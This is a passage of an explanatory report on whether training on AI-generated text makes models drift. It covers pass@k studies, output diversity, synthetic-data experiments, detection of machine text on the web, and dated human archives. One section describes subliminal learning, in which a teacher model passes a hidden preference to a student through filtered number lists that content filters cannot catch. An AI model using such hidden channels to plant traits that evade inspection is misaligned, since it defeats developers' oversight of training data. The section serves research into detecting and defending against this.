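The trained model is clearly better for someone who wants one answer, but with three or more attempts, the untrained model solves more of the problems. On the 20 problems that need a diagram, the success rate for a single attempt has fallen from 50% to 10%.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* proves that when different strategies suit different problems, every update that raises pass@1 must lower success on some problem. The proof assumes that the model uses the same mix of strategies for every problem. In the example, a model that learned to recognise when a problem needs a diagram could improve on all 100 problems, so the theorem does not rule out training that improves both measures.

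*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves. During training, the model usually makes a few attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight will fail 92% of the time. The check then has no right answer to reward, while training on easier problems keeps changing the model.

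As a simple fix, the researchers trained the model as usual on problems for which the base model had produced enough correct answers, and kept it close to its original behaviour on the rest. In a study of 3,000 problems, the model trained the ordinary way could no longer solve some problems it had rarely solved before, but the modified training preserved the rare solutions. At least some of the narrowing is therefore avoidable.

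In 2025 a group at Nvidia responded to Yue and colleagues with a method called ProRL. They trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. This is evidence that training can add abilities as well as sharpen them, but repeated failure doesn't prove that the base model couldn't solve those problems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

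The comparison loses its meaning if $k$ is too large. A language model typically gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. Lucky guesses are a more practical concern. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, someone guessing at random has a 64% chance of hitting it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer helps, provided the verifier doesn't consistently miss some kind of error that could turn up in that many attempts.

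Most of these experiments compare one model before and after training, so they do not measure recursion directly. Over several generations of models, drift would lower pass@k without raising pass@1. If both rose, that would be refinement, with no sign that rare solutions were being lost. If pass@1 rises while pass@k falls, as in the example, the model has improved but some rare solutions are at risk. If the developer then trains the next model on only one answer per problem, that model will learn even fewer of them.

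### Variety within and between models

Collapse, meaning shrinking variety, should be easiest to see in open-ended work, where many different answers are good. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 real open-ended requests and compared how language models answered them. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different developers gave very similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, for instance, many wrote that time is a river or a weaver.

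This is good evidence that chatbots give a narrow range of answers, but training on AI output need not be the cause. Training on people's preferences also makes less popular answers rarer, so a developer could make a very repetitive chatbot from a base model trained without any AI output.

The two causes also need different remedies. If preference training causes the narrowing, the base model still has the variety, and the developer can recover it by changing the post-training. If recursion causes it, the base model has lost the variety, and the developer needs human text to restore it.

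To separate the effects of training on AI output from those of preference training, researchers would have to compare successive generations of base models, which have had no post-training. If only the chatbots produce a narrow range of output, preference training is the likely cause. If later base models produce a narrower range than earlier ones of the same size and design, training on AI output becomes a more plausible explanation, though a change in the choice of web pages could also be the cause.

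The causes can also combine. Suppose people use ten metaphors for time equally often. A chatbot uses one of them 70% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other nine. People post its answers until those answers make up 20% of the text on the subject, and a new base model learns that mixture exactly.

| | Share of the preferred metaphor | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
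| People | 10% | 90% |
| Chatbot | 70% | 50% |
| Next base model | 22% | 88% |

The new base model uses the preferred metaphor more than twice as often as people did, though its overall variety has hardly changed. The next round of preference training will start from that higher rate. Measuring how often particular answers occur can reveal a shift that a general measure of variety misses.

Similarity between models is even harder to interpret. Two models may agree because one learned from the other, or because both learned from the same human web pages. They may also agree because they are right. All good models should give the same capital for Mongolia, and refinement should produce agreement on such questions. For open-ended questions, researchers need a human baseline. If a hundred people writing without AI also chose rivers most of the time, a model that did so would only be matching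 them. The baseline should come from before chatbots were common, because using chatbots may narrow people's own ideas.

More variety isn't always better either, since a model that picked words at random would score very well on most measures of diversity. Drift would appear as a loss of answers that are both good and different, so researchers have to judge quality separately from diversity, preferably without using another model that has the same tendencies.

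### The same model with different data

Comparing successive commercial models can never fully isolate the effect of synthetic data, because developers change many other things at once. Researchers can address this by training models that differ only in their share of synthetic data.

Kang and colleagues did this at scale in 2025, in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, with more than 1,000 language models. The synthetic text included web pages that a model had rephrased and textbooks that a model had written. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. But a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster when there was a lot of data. Textbook-style text alone gave notably higher loss on many kinds of text, and mixtures containing it showed some of the patterns that theories of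 collapse predict.

Synthetic data therefore has no single effect. A rephrased page keeps most of what a person wrote, while a generated textbook depends much more on what the generator learned in training, and this difference may explain the results. The experiment also covered only one generation, so it might have missed a small harm that could build up over ten.

Experiments that test whether synthetic text harms a model need a control trained on the same amount of human text. If a model trained on 70 billion human and 30 billion synthetic tokens does worse than one trained on 100 billion human tokens, the synthetic text may have harmed it, or the cause may be the 30 billion fewer human tokens. A third model, trained on only the 70 billion human tokens, would distinguish these explanations. If the mixed model beats this third model, the synthetic text helped, even if more human text would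 have helped more.

The choice of generator matters for the same reason. If a large model writes the data for a small one, the small one gains from knowledge its own training data lacked. This distillation is useful, but it doesn't show what would happen if a model of the same size had written the data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used a similar design to separate improvements in data from improvements in models. They trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. The newer collections came from broader web scraping and better filtering, so the result doesn't measure the effect of synthetic data, but it does show how easily a change in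 the data could be mistaken for a change in the model.

Patel and Han chose tests of ability over loss on a fixed text because the models had trained on different data, and a model whose training data happens to resemble the text has an advantage. That is a good reason not to rank models by loss alone, but a study of drift needs both measures. Loss on human text shows whether a model has moved away from human writing, and tests of ability show whether it has gained anything.

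### Forecasting the loss of rare types

Running many generations for every possible mixture of data would take a lot of computation. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) proposes forecasting the outcome from much shorter experiments.

One setup is a loop in which each model trains on 128 examples, some real and the rest generated by the previous model. A rare type makes up a small share of the real data, and its most typical examples are called its core. A run fails if, after six rounds, core examples appear less than half as often in the model's output as in the real data.

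Part of what happens in each round is chance, which can be calculated without an experiment. For example, if each round includes 40 real examples and the rare type makes up 5% of real data, a round will include two rare examples on average, and about 13% of rounds will include none. The other part is how a particular kind of model responds to its training set, which the researchers measure by training many separate models for one generation each.

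They then combine the two parts. Let $\mu$ contain the probability of each possible number of rare examples in the first training set. A matrix $P_t$ gives the probability of moving from each number in round $t$ to each number in the next, and $h$ gives the probability of failure for each final number. The risk after six rounds is

$$R=\mu P_0P_1P_2P_3P_4P_5\,h.$$

Zhang and colleagues' method is mostly "single-generation", but they also run a few short chains over several rounds to see what kinds of output the models should be trained on. They still need far fewer training runs than they would to estimate the risk from full chains. In one comparison on images, their forecasts were off by an average of 4.0 percentage points after 5,694 runs, while the full-chain estimates were off by an average of 6.4 points after 18,816 runs.

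Their main image experiment shows why counting categories is not enough. They trained models on small pictures of T-shirts and bags, with bags as the rare type at 20%. In each round, 72 of the 128 pictures were real. They slightly altered the synthetic pictures before training the next model on them.

After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags. But the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level, compared with 82% when nothing disturbed the pictures. The disturbance turned some T-shirts into shapes that the classifier took for bags, and turned typical bags into odd ones. Anyone who checked only the number of bags would have thought the rare type was being preserved.

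The forecasts were close to the observed failure rates. With the disturbance, the method predicted a failure risk of 34.6%, and 35.4% of the runs failed. Without it, the method predicted 10.9%, and 8.9% failed.

In tests on ten kinds of model with simple two-dimensional data, nine had average errors between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. The tenth, a standard image-generation method called DDIM, had an error of 16.4 points. Its output kept changing from round to round, with more and more outliers, so one generation didn't predict the next one well. Stopping its sampling process early reduced the error to 4.9 points.

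This seriously limits the method as an early-warning system, because developers would most want to predict fast and worsening drift. Checking the method against a few longer chains can reveal the problem. Zhang and colleagues did not test language models, where a rare type and its core are much harder to define. Their forecasts also depend on the kind of disturbance. A forecast calibrated without any disturbance predicted a risk of 8.8% when the true risk was 35.4%.

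### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All the tests so far look for changes that researchers already know how to measure. A model can also pick up something unexpected. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model's preference for owls passed to another through unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe how such an experiment works and repeat it with several animals. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats. When the researchers ask about its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

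A filter for mentions of cats would remove nothing from these lists of numbers. Inspection can still catch false statements, abuse and other visible faults. But to find a hidden trait, researchers have to test the student's behaviour and compare it with that of a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. Without the control, they might mistake a preference the student already had for one it learned from the numbers.

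A new preference for cats is drift, because it doesn't improve results on any independent test. A useful trait, such as a habit of checking calculations, might conceivably pass between models the same way and count as refinement. Hidden transfer alone therefore doesn't show whether a change is drift or refinement.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. The effect weakened or vanished when the add-on's rank, a setting that determines its capacity, was too low or too high. It also disappeared when they retrained the whole model.

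The effect also depended on the short instruction placed at the start of each conversation. In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, the figure rose to 50.4% when the test used the same opening instruction as the training. It was 12.9% with no instruction and 19.9% with an instruction that called the model ChatGPT. A test that uses only one instruction could therefore miss a trait that the student shows under others.

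Among other models, Nief and colleagues saw the effect in versions of Qwen and Gemma but not in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its customisation service trains them, so nobody outside the company can check whether the explanation also holds for those models.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an account of how the trait passes from teacher to student. It identifies a direction in the teacher's internal activity that corresponds to the trait. Removing that direction's influence from the training data prevented the effect, and adding it made a student mention cats about 20 times as often as an untrained one. Removing this influence could become a practical defence, but only against traits that developers already know to look for.

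The student may not show the same trait as the teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that a teacher's preference for one could raise the student's preference for a related one. Nief and colleagues similarly noticed that students of teachers that preferred wolves often named the wolverine. A search for one exact word would miss such cases.

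*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says that subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model, but cites newer work in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects. Such varied questions are closer to real synthetic training data, which is rarely just lists of numbers.

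Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they retrained the whole model, which is somewhat reassuring for recursive pretraining because pretraining also changes the whole model. But they tested short additional training on small open models, not pretraining on billions of tokens. Their results apply more directly to companies that customise existing models with LoRA, where the hidden channel remains a real possibility.

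### The tests side by side

| Test | Drift predicts | Refinement predicts | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on old human text, with the tail separate | Loss rises, first on rare material, with no gain elsewhere | Loss falls, or rises alongside an independent gain | Model-written test text, new tokenizers, leaked tests, averages |
| One attempt against many | Pass@k falls and pass@1 does not rise | Pass@1 rises; pass@k holds if rare solutions survive | Lucky guesses, too few attempts, faulty verifiers |
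| Variety within and between models | Later base models give fewer good and different answers | Models agree more on correct answers and stay varied elsewhere | Preference training, shared human sources, no human baseline |
| Same model, different synthetic shares | More synthetic data worsens both human-text loss and ability | Ability improves at equal computing cost | Less human text in the mixture, a stronger generator, only one generation |
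| Forecasts for rare types | The typical core of a rare type shrinks | The core survives while independent scores improve | Stable category counts, drift that speeds up |
| Search for hidden traits | The student gains a useless or harmful trait from clean-looking data | Any trait that passes improves an independent score | No control student, changed instructions, related traits |

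## Can human writing be told from machine writing by reading it?

Developers need to recognise model output if they want to keep it out of their training data or measure how much is there. A hidden watermark or a signed record of the author can show where a text came from, but most web pages have neither, so developers have to judge from the words alone.

### How much machine writing is on the web?

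Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of AI in 490,000 English-language web pages for the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* The pages came from Common Crawl, a public web archive that AI developers also use for training. The researchers randomly selected 10,000 pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026 and ran them through Open Pangram, a freely available AI detector.

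The detector flagged 10% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot as written or substantially edited by AI. Across the 2026 snapshots, it flagged 9.4% of pages on .com addresses, 4.6% on .org, and about 1% on .edu and .gov.

Open Pangram also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed. Language models wrote hardly any web text then, so nearly all of these were false alarms. The Pew Research Center found that a commercial detector from the same company flagged very few of the old pages. If Open Pangram still wrongly flags human pages at the 1% rate, about one of the ten percentage points for July 2026 is spurious. That error is small compared with the overall figure, but it matters a great deal for government sites. Open Pangram flagged only five of 669 .gov pages (0.76%) in 2026, and all five could be false alarms.

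A snapshot includes pages that went online decades ago, so AI's share of new pages must be higher than 10%. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, it was 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, and they are not a random sample. News sites and blogs usually date what they publish, while a plumber's home page or a shop's price list usually has no date. If people use AI more for blog posts than for price lists, the 35% figure overstates AI's share of all new writing.

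For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages newly archived over the 33 months to May 2025 and took the longest paragraph of each. They found that AI had written or helped to write roughly 35% of new sites by mid-2025. Pew's number is the same but covers a different period. It includes everything dated from late 2022 to mid-2026, including the early months when few people used chatbots, while the 35% found here covers only pages that were new in mid-2025.

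Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI pages were on average 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and that months with more AI writing had more similar pages overall. They found no significant relation between the amount of AI writing and either factual errors or uniformity of style. A correlation over 33 months can't show that AI made pages more similar, and the AI pages may be alike partly because people use AI to write about a narrower set of subjects.

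Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same archive and free detector on 5.1 million pages in all languages. They estimated the share in August 2026 at about 24% overall and 33% for English pages, which is three times Pew's figure for the month before.

They corrected for AI text that the detector misses, but this explains little of the gap. If Open Pangram caught 72% of AI text, as it did in one of their tests, the same correction would raise Pew's 10% to about 13%. They also left out pages with under 500 characters of main text, such as login pages, which removed 42% of the archived pages. Even if none of those pages contained AI writing, including them would only lower the 33% to about 19%. The rest of the difference may come from how each team extracted the text and how much AI editing a page needed to be counted.

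Both teams found large differences between kinds of site. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 12% of pages on the best-connected sites, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union, contain AI writing, compared with 27.5% on the least connected, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. A developer could therefore reduce the share of AI writing considerably just by choosing well-connected sites. But excluding the small sites would probably also remove much of the tail of human writing.

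### How a detector works

Open Pangram is a language model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that the company Pangram trained further to rate text. The training examples include human texts paired with versions that models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 generated or edited. Training adjusts the detector until its ratings match the known answers, which range from fully human through AI-edited to fully AI-generated. It then gives each new page a number between 0 and 1, and the user decides how high the number must be for the page to count as AI. Pew's researchers chose 0.2 because it brought the results close to the commercial version's. The commercial detector scores long texts in segments and combines the results, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

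A trained detector picks up many small habits of word choice and sentence structure. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), "notably" appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often. People use these words too, so no single habit proves that AI wrote or edited a text.

Binoculars, another well-known detector, works without labelled examples. It relies on language models' tendency to predict machine-written text well. It divides a text's perplexity under one model by a measure of how surprising a second model's predictions would be to the first at the same points. This adjusts for topic, so a machine-written text on an odd topic doesn't pass as human merely because it is hard to predict.

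General chatbots can now also tell human writing from machine writing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models single documents and asked who had written them. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about the prose 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time.

### How often detectors are wrong

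Detectors can flag human text or miss machine text, and a stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but increases misses. Several teams measured these errors in 2026. Visokay and colleagues used web pages from before 2022 to find false alarms and existing collections of AI text to find misses. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite abstracts that a scientific journal had published between 2009 and 2018. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, combined 24 public collections. *IdeaLens* (2026) gives averages over 19 sets of model-written documents.

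| Detector | Tested by | Machine text caught | Human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram | Visokay and colleagues | 72% in English, 36% in other languages | 4.5% of English pages, 28.5% of bilingual pages |
| Open Pangram | *IdeaLens* | 82% | – |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | Nakajima and Mizuno | 20% to 94%, depending on the model | 1 of 5,000 |
| Pangram 4 | Visokay and colleagues | 71% in languages other than English | 2 of 20,100 |
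| Pangram 4 | *IdeaLens* | 97% | – |
| Pangram 4.1 | Desai and colleagues | 97% | 0 of 9,687 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Desai and colleagues | 97% | 1 of 9,687 |

The commercial detectors almost never flag human writing. The free one flagged 1% of the human-written benchmark texts that Visokay and colleagues used to set its cut-off, but its false-alarm rate is much higher on real web pages. Its false alarms cluster on particular sites, which suggests it sometimes reacts to page templates rather than the prose.

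How much machine text goes undetected depends heavily on which model wrote it. Pangram 3.3.2 missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites but 80% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an openly available Meta model and the newest in the test.

Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors to see how such failures arise. Detectors trained only on Meta's earlier models caught more than 99% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer's immediate predecessor but 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Detectors trained on versions of the newer GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Detection carried over best between models with similar vocabularies, whichever company had made them.

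Filtering machine text out of training data is difficult because old machine text stays on the web, so the filter has to recognise the output of every generation of models at once. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors side by side, the detectors caught nearly all the machine text but also flagged 12% of human abstracts as machine-written. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged under 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

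Text that a person and a model produced together is even harder to classify, partly because people disagree about how to label it. Desai and colleagues count a human text as AI prose once a model has edited it, even if the model changed only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only if the amount of editing passes a threshold. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram's free model detected 59% to 76% of passages that AI had edited, polished or rewritten, but only 6% to 13% of those with minor changes. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram's commercial detector flagged about 80% of abstracts that a model had refined, while its competitor GPTZero flagged about half.

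Counting a detector's "mixed" verdicts as AI catches more of this text but produces more false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted mixed and less confident verdicts as AI.

Good detectors also disagree about individual texts. In the newspaper study, GPTZero judged 108 of 500 articles to be human that Pangram had labelled as AI. Pew's two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance because most pages are human-written.

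A detector's flag is more likely to be right when machine writing is common where the text came from. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine text and flags 1% of human text. If models wrote 35% of the pages, 98% of its flags are right, but if they wrote 1%, fewer than half are. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of the text. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case.

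Most of these figures also describe text that nobody had tried to disguise. Deliberate evasion can lower detection rates a great deal.

### Is there a limit in principle?

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) gives a limit on how well any detector can do. The limit depends on the total variation distance $V$ between human and machine text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts. $V$ is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

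A detector in effect picks a set of texts to flag. By the definition of $V$, machine text can fall into that set at most $V$ more often than human text does:

$$\text{machine text caught}\;\le\;\text{human text flagged}+V.$$

If $V$ is 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human text can catch at most 21% of machine text. Averaging this limit over all false-alarm rates gives

$$\text{AUROC}\;\le\;\frac12+V-\frac{V^2}{2},$$

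where AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5. The limit is about 0.60 when $V$ is 0.1, 0.68 when it is 0.2 and 0.88 when it is 0.5.

The bound holds, but it makes detection hopeless only if $V$ becomes small. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models imitate people more closely. They support this with measurements showing that larger versions of GPT-2 produced text closer to human web text.

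The results from 2026 suggest the opposite, at least for chatbots. A detector can catch 97% of machine text while flagging practically no human text only if $V$ is about 0.97 or more for the texts in the test. Because of post-training, a more capable chatbot is not necessarily better at imitating human writing. Styles also differ enough between companies that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the developer of 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

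Text from models that only continue text and have no chatbot training may be harder to detect. Dolezal and colleagues found that the detector Pangram v3 did not detect the output of two such models from OpenAI. Another detector, Binoculars, gave consistent results for them, so Pangram may have failed only because its training examples came from chatbots.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but point out that it applies to one sample at a time. If a detector can examine several independent samples from the same source, the distance between human and machine approaches 1 exponentially fast, unless it was exactly zero to begin with. To reach an AUROC of $A$, the best detector needs a number of samples that grows as

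$$n\;\propto\;\frac{1}{V^2}\,\log\frac{1}{1-A}.$$

For example, suppose a habit appears in 55% of a model's sentences and 45% of people's, and the sentences are otherwise alike. Then $V$ is 0.1 for one sentence, and the best guess about its author is right 55% of the time. With 100 independent sentences the best guess is right 84% of the time, and with 400, 98%. If the two rates differed by half as much, the same accuracy would take four times as many sentences. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, giving a simple detector two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

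Sentences in one article share a subject and a style, so each adds less information than an independent sample would, and Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem for dependent samples requires more of them. Many web pages are also short, and nobody can group anonymous pages by author without already knowing who wrote them. More samples can therefore help classify a social media account with hundreds of posts, but not the single short page that a training filter has to classify.

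### Counting without identifying

It is much easier to estimate how much machine text a large collection contains than to say which texts those are. Let $p$ be the share of machine text, and suppose that a detector flags a share $a$ of machine text and a share $b$ of human text. The share it flags overall is $q=ap+b(1-p)$, so

$$p=\frac{q-b}{a-b}.$$

A detector that flags 60% of machine-written texts and 40% of human-written ones is almost useless for judging a single page. But if it flags 45% of 100,000 pages, the estimated machine-written share is 25%, because 45% is a quarter of the way from 40% to 60%. The sampling error of that estimate is less than two percentage points.

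The detector's error rates are the weakest part of this estimate. If it actually flagged 41% of human pages, the correct estimate would be 21%, and checking more pages would not reveal the mistake.

Visokay and colleagues therefore measured false alarms on old pages from the same archive, separately for different languages, kinds of site and lengths of text. They also ran the English pages through a second detector, Binoculars, and found that its false alarms were unrelated to Open Pangram's. Of 1.77 million old pages, both detectors flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. Misses are harder to measure, because nobody has a labelled sample of today's AI-written web pages. Much of the labelled AI text in their study came from models of around 2023. If Open Pangram misses more text from newer models, the true share is above 24%.

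Even simple counts can reveal a change across many pages. Bestvater and colleagues found that pages published after ChatGPT's release had about 6 em dashes per 10,000 words in early 2023 and 11 in early 2026. For a 500-word page, that is an average rise from about 0.3 dashes to 0.6, which is too small to show whether a model wrote any particular page. The rise is unmistakable over thousands of pages, though part of it may come from people who have picked up the models' style.

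### Does filtering protect training?

A filter has to judge pages one by one. Suppose models wrote 35 of every 100 new pages, and a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly removes 1% of the human ones. That leaves 3.5 machine pages and about 64 human pages, so about 5% of the remaining pages are machine-written. If the filter catches only half of the machine pages, the share is about 21%. If it catches a fifth, as Pangram 3.3.2 did with Muse-Glimmer, the share is about 30%, only slightly below the original 35%.

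The machine-written pages that survive filtering come disproportionately from models that the detector doesn't recognise, so the next model would learn more from those models than from others. Filtering can also remove human text unevenly. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages written by humans, and removing that share could damage the tail that developers want to protect.

Cost may push developers towards weaker detectors. At the list prices Desai and colleagues give, checking 1,000 documents costs $376 with Pangram 4.1 and $27 with the chatbot GPT-6.1 Sol. An average Common Crawl snapshot has about 1.6 billion pages with enough text to check. If those pages were as long as the test documents, checking them would cost roughly $600 million with Pangram or $43 million with GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers can run the free detector on their own computers.

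Even so, an imperfect detector may be good enough to prevent model collapse. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson and colleagues (2025) used a detector's predictions to resample a mixture of human and synthetic text, then trained two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on the result. Resampling prevented collapse for every text-generation method they tested. These were the methods that had caused the worst collapse, as judged by the models' performance, the quality of the data and its resemblance to human writing.

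When the pool held equal amounts of human and synthetic text, models trained on the resampled data did better than models trained on the human text alone. Some of the synthetic text must have been useful, and a perfect filter would have discarded it. But resampling can't favour human text if the detector gives it the same score as a new model's output, so the method would probably protect less against text from a model like Muse-Glimmer.

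A filter that removed all machine writing would also discard correct new proofs written by machines. It would help less at the example's 35% synthetic share than when most of the data is synthetic, the case in which Turgeman and Tirer calculated the largest gains.

### Testing a whole collection

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose testing a collection as a whole before anyone trains on it. Their program measures the variety of the vocabulary, how steeply the frequencies of word sequences fall off towards the rare ones, and how much three small language models differ in how well they predict each text. Synthetic text should have a narrower vocabulary and fewer rare sequences, and the three models should differ less. The program combines the measurements into one score,

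$$s=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)},$$

where $f$ contains the three measurements for the collection, $\mu$ their averages in a reference sample of human text, and $\Sigma$ describes how they normally vary, separately and together. A high score means that the combination would be unusual for human writing.

The scores ranked 36 artificial collections by contamination almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Vocabulary alone did slightly better, at 0.97. However, the test was easy because the contamination consisted of repetitive sentences the researchers had written by hand, not fluent chatbot text.

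The false alarm rate depended on how the researchers set the threshold. They aimed for 5%, but a simple method flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopaedic text, most of it imitations written from templates. When they set the threshold using a separate set of clean texts, the rate was between 4% and 7% for every kind of writing.

Myakala and colleagues then tried removing the most suspicious parts of a collection that contained eight invented facts. The contamination had not stopped a model from learning the facts, so there was no damage to repair. When they removed 75% of the collection, the model's recall of the facts fell from 100% to 75% in one version, because the program had run out of contaminated text and begun deleting the facts.

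None of the contaminated text came from a recursive loop, so the experiments don't show whether such a test could detect how many generations a text has passed through. The test also needs a reference sample known to be written by people, as does Visokay and colleagues' correction for false alarms. If that sample already contains chatbot text, the test will count some of the contamination as normal human writing.

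## Can records and archives preserve a human reference?

To check an AI detector's accuracy, researchers need writing they know is human. They can't use the detector to find it, because they would have to trust its results first. A record made when a text appeared, such as a library's dated copy or a digital signature, gives evidence of the text's origin that doesn't depend on its wording.

### Steel from before the bomb

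People often compare writing from before ChatGPT to steel from before the atomic bomb. Nuclear tests put radioactive fallout into the air, and some of it ended up in new steel. Makers of Geiger counters therefore looked for older steel, some of it from shipwrecks, according to Scientific American. *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (2025) reports that the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald applied the comparison to training data on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release.

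Old steel is a poor comparison for old training data. Lab News' *Epochs of contamination* points out that scientists needed fairly little old steel, that one battleship could supply enough for many Geiger counters, and that modern steelmaking produces clean metal anyway. Developers need enormous amounts of text, and new web text is becoming less clean. Unlike old steel, old writing also goes out of date.

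The comparison with old steel works much better for measurement, which is what the steel was used for. A few thousand texts of known date are enough to check how often a detector raises false alarms, or to test whether successive models are getting worse at predicting human writing.

### What a dated archive keeps

A text's date has to come from someone other than its author, because a blogger can rewrite a 2019 post with a chatbot in 2026 and leave the old date at the top. The Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, records when it made each copy, so a historian can compare the two versions. A library can also publish a file's hash, a short code that a program calculates from the contents. Changing a single letter gives a different code, so if a newspaper printed the hash in 2021, the file must have existed by then.

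An early date makes machine writing unlikely but doesn't exclude it. In 2019 Springer Nature published a computer-written survey of research on lithium-ion batteries. Such cases were too rare to make much difference to a large archive, but someone studying a single text can't ignore them.

Archives also preserve some people's writing much better than others'. In June 2025 Harvard University began releasing nearly a million old books to AI researchers, in 254 languages and dating back to the 15th century (*AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?*, The Christian Science Monitor, 2025). But almost no one in those centuries published a book. The collection consists of books whose copyright has expired, so it also lacks most writing from recent decades, which would be the most useful for comparison with today's models.

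Shumailov told Scientific American that the news of the past 100 years would not predict today's, because technology, vocabulary and people's understanding of the issues have all changed. Adding more old texts to an archive doesn't correct for such changes. Suppose some feature of human writing, such as average sentence length, changes by 0.02 standard deviations a year. After five years, the archive's average is off by 0.1 standard deviations. A random sample of 100 new human texts would be about as accurate, since its typical error is also $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$. After ten years, the archive's average is off by 0.2, and 25 new texts would be about as accurate.

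An ageing archive can also make a model seem to drift from human writing when it hasn't. A model that adapts to how people write now may get worse at predicting human text from 2019, so a researcher needs some new human text alongside the old.

### Why AI companies buy old books

Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the originals away, according to court records described in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam'* (Sataua, 2026). A federal judge ruled that training models on legally purchased books was fair use. Anthropic told Sataua that none of its programs acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books.

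Amazon does something similar. *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (Maiberg, 2026) describes how a bookseller hid a tracking device in an anonymous order for about 1,000 books. The device ended up at an Amazon site in Las Vegas, where employees said their only work was cutting up and scanning large shipments of books. Amazon confirmed that it buys books to "develop and improve" its products and services.

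It is less clear whether these companies want the books because people wrote them. Printed books also contain a lot of good text that isn't online, which would make them valuable even if chatbots had never existed. A company called 2077AI sent Dutch booksellers a list of 3,001 titles, most of them academic books from 2020 and 2021, just before ChatGPT. The dates suggest that it may have wanted human writing, but the company did not answer Sataua's questions about the books' purpose.

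In July 2026, 404 Media reported that the book database ISBNdb was offering to find printed books for AI training. The story was widely repeated, but it too was weaker than it looked. ISBNdb then removed the offer, called it a test of market interest and said it had never bought, scanned or sold a book.

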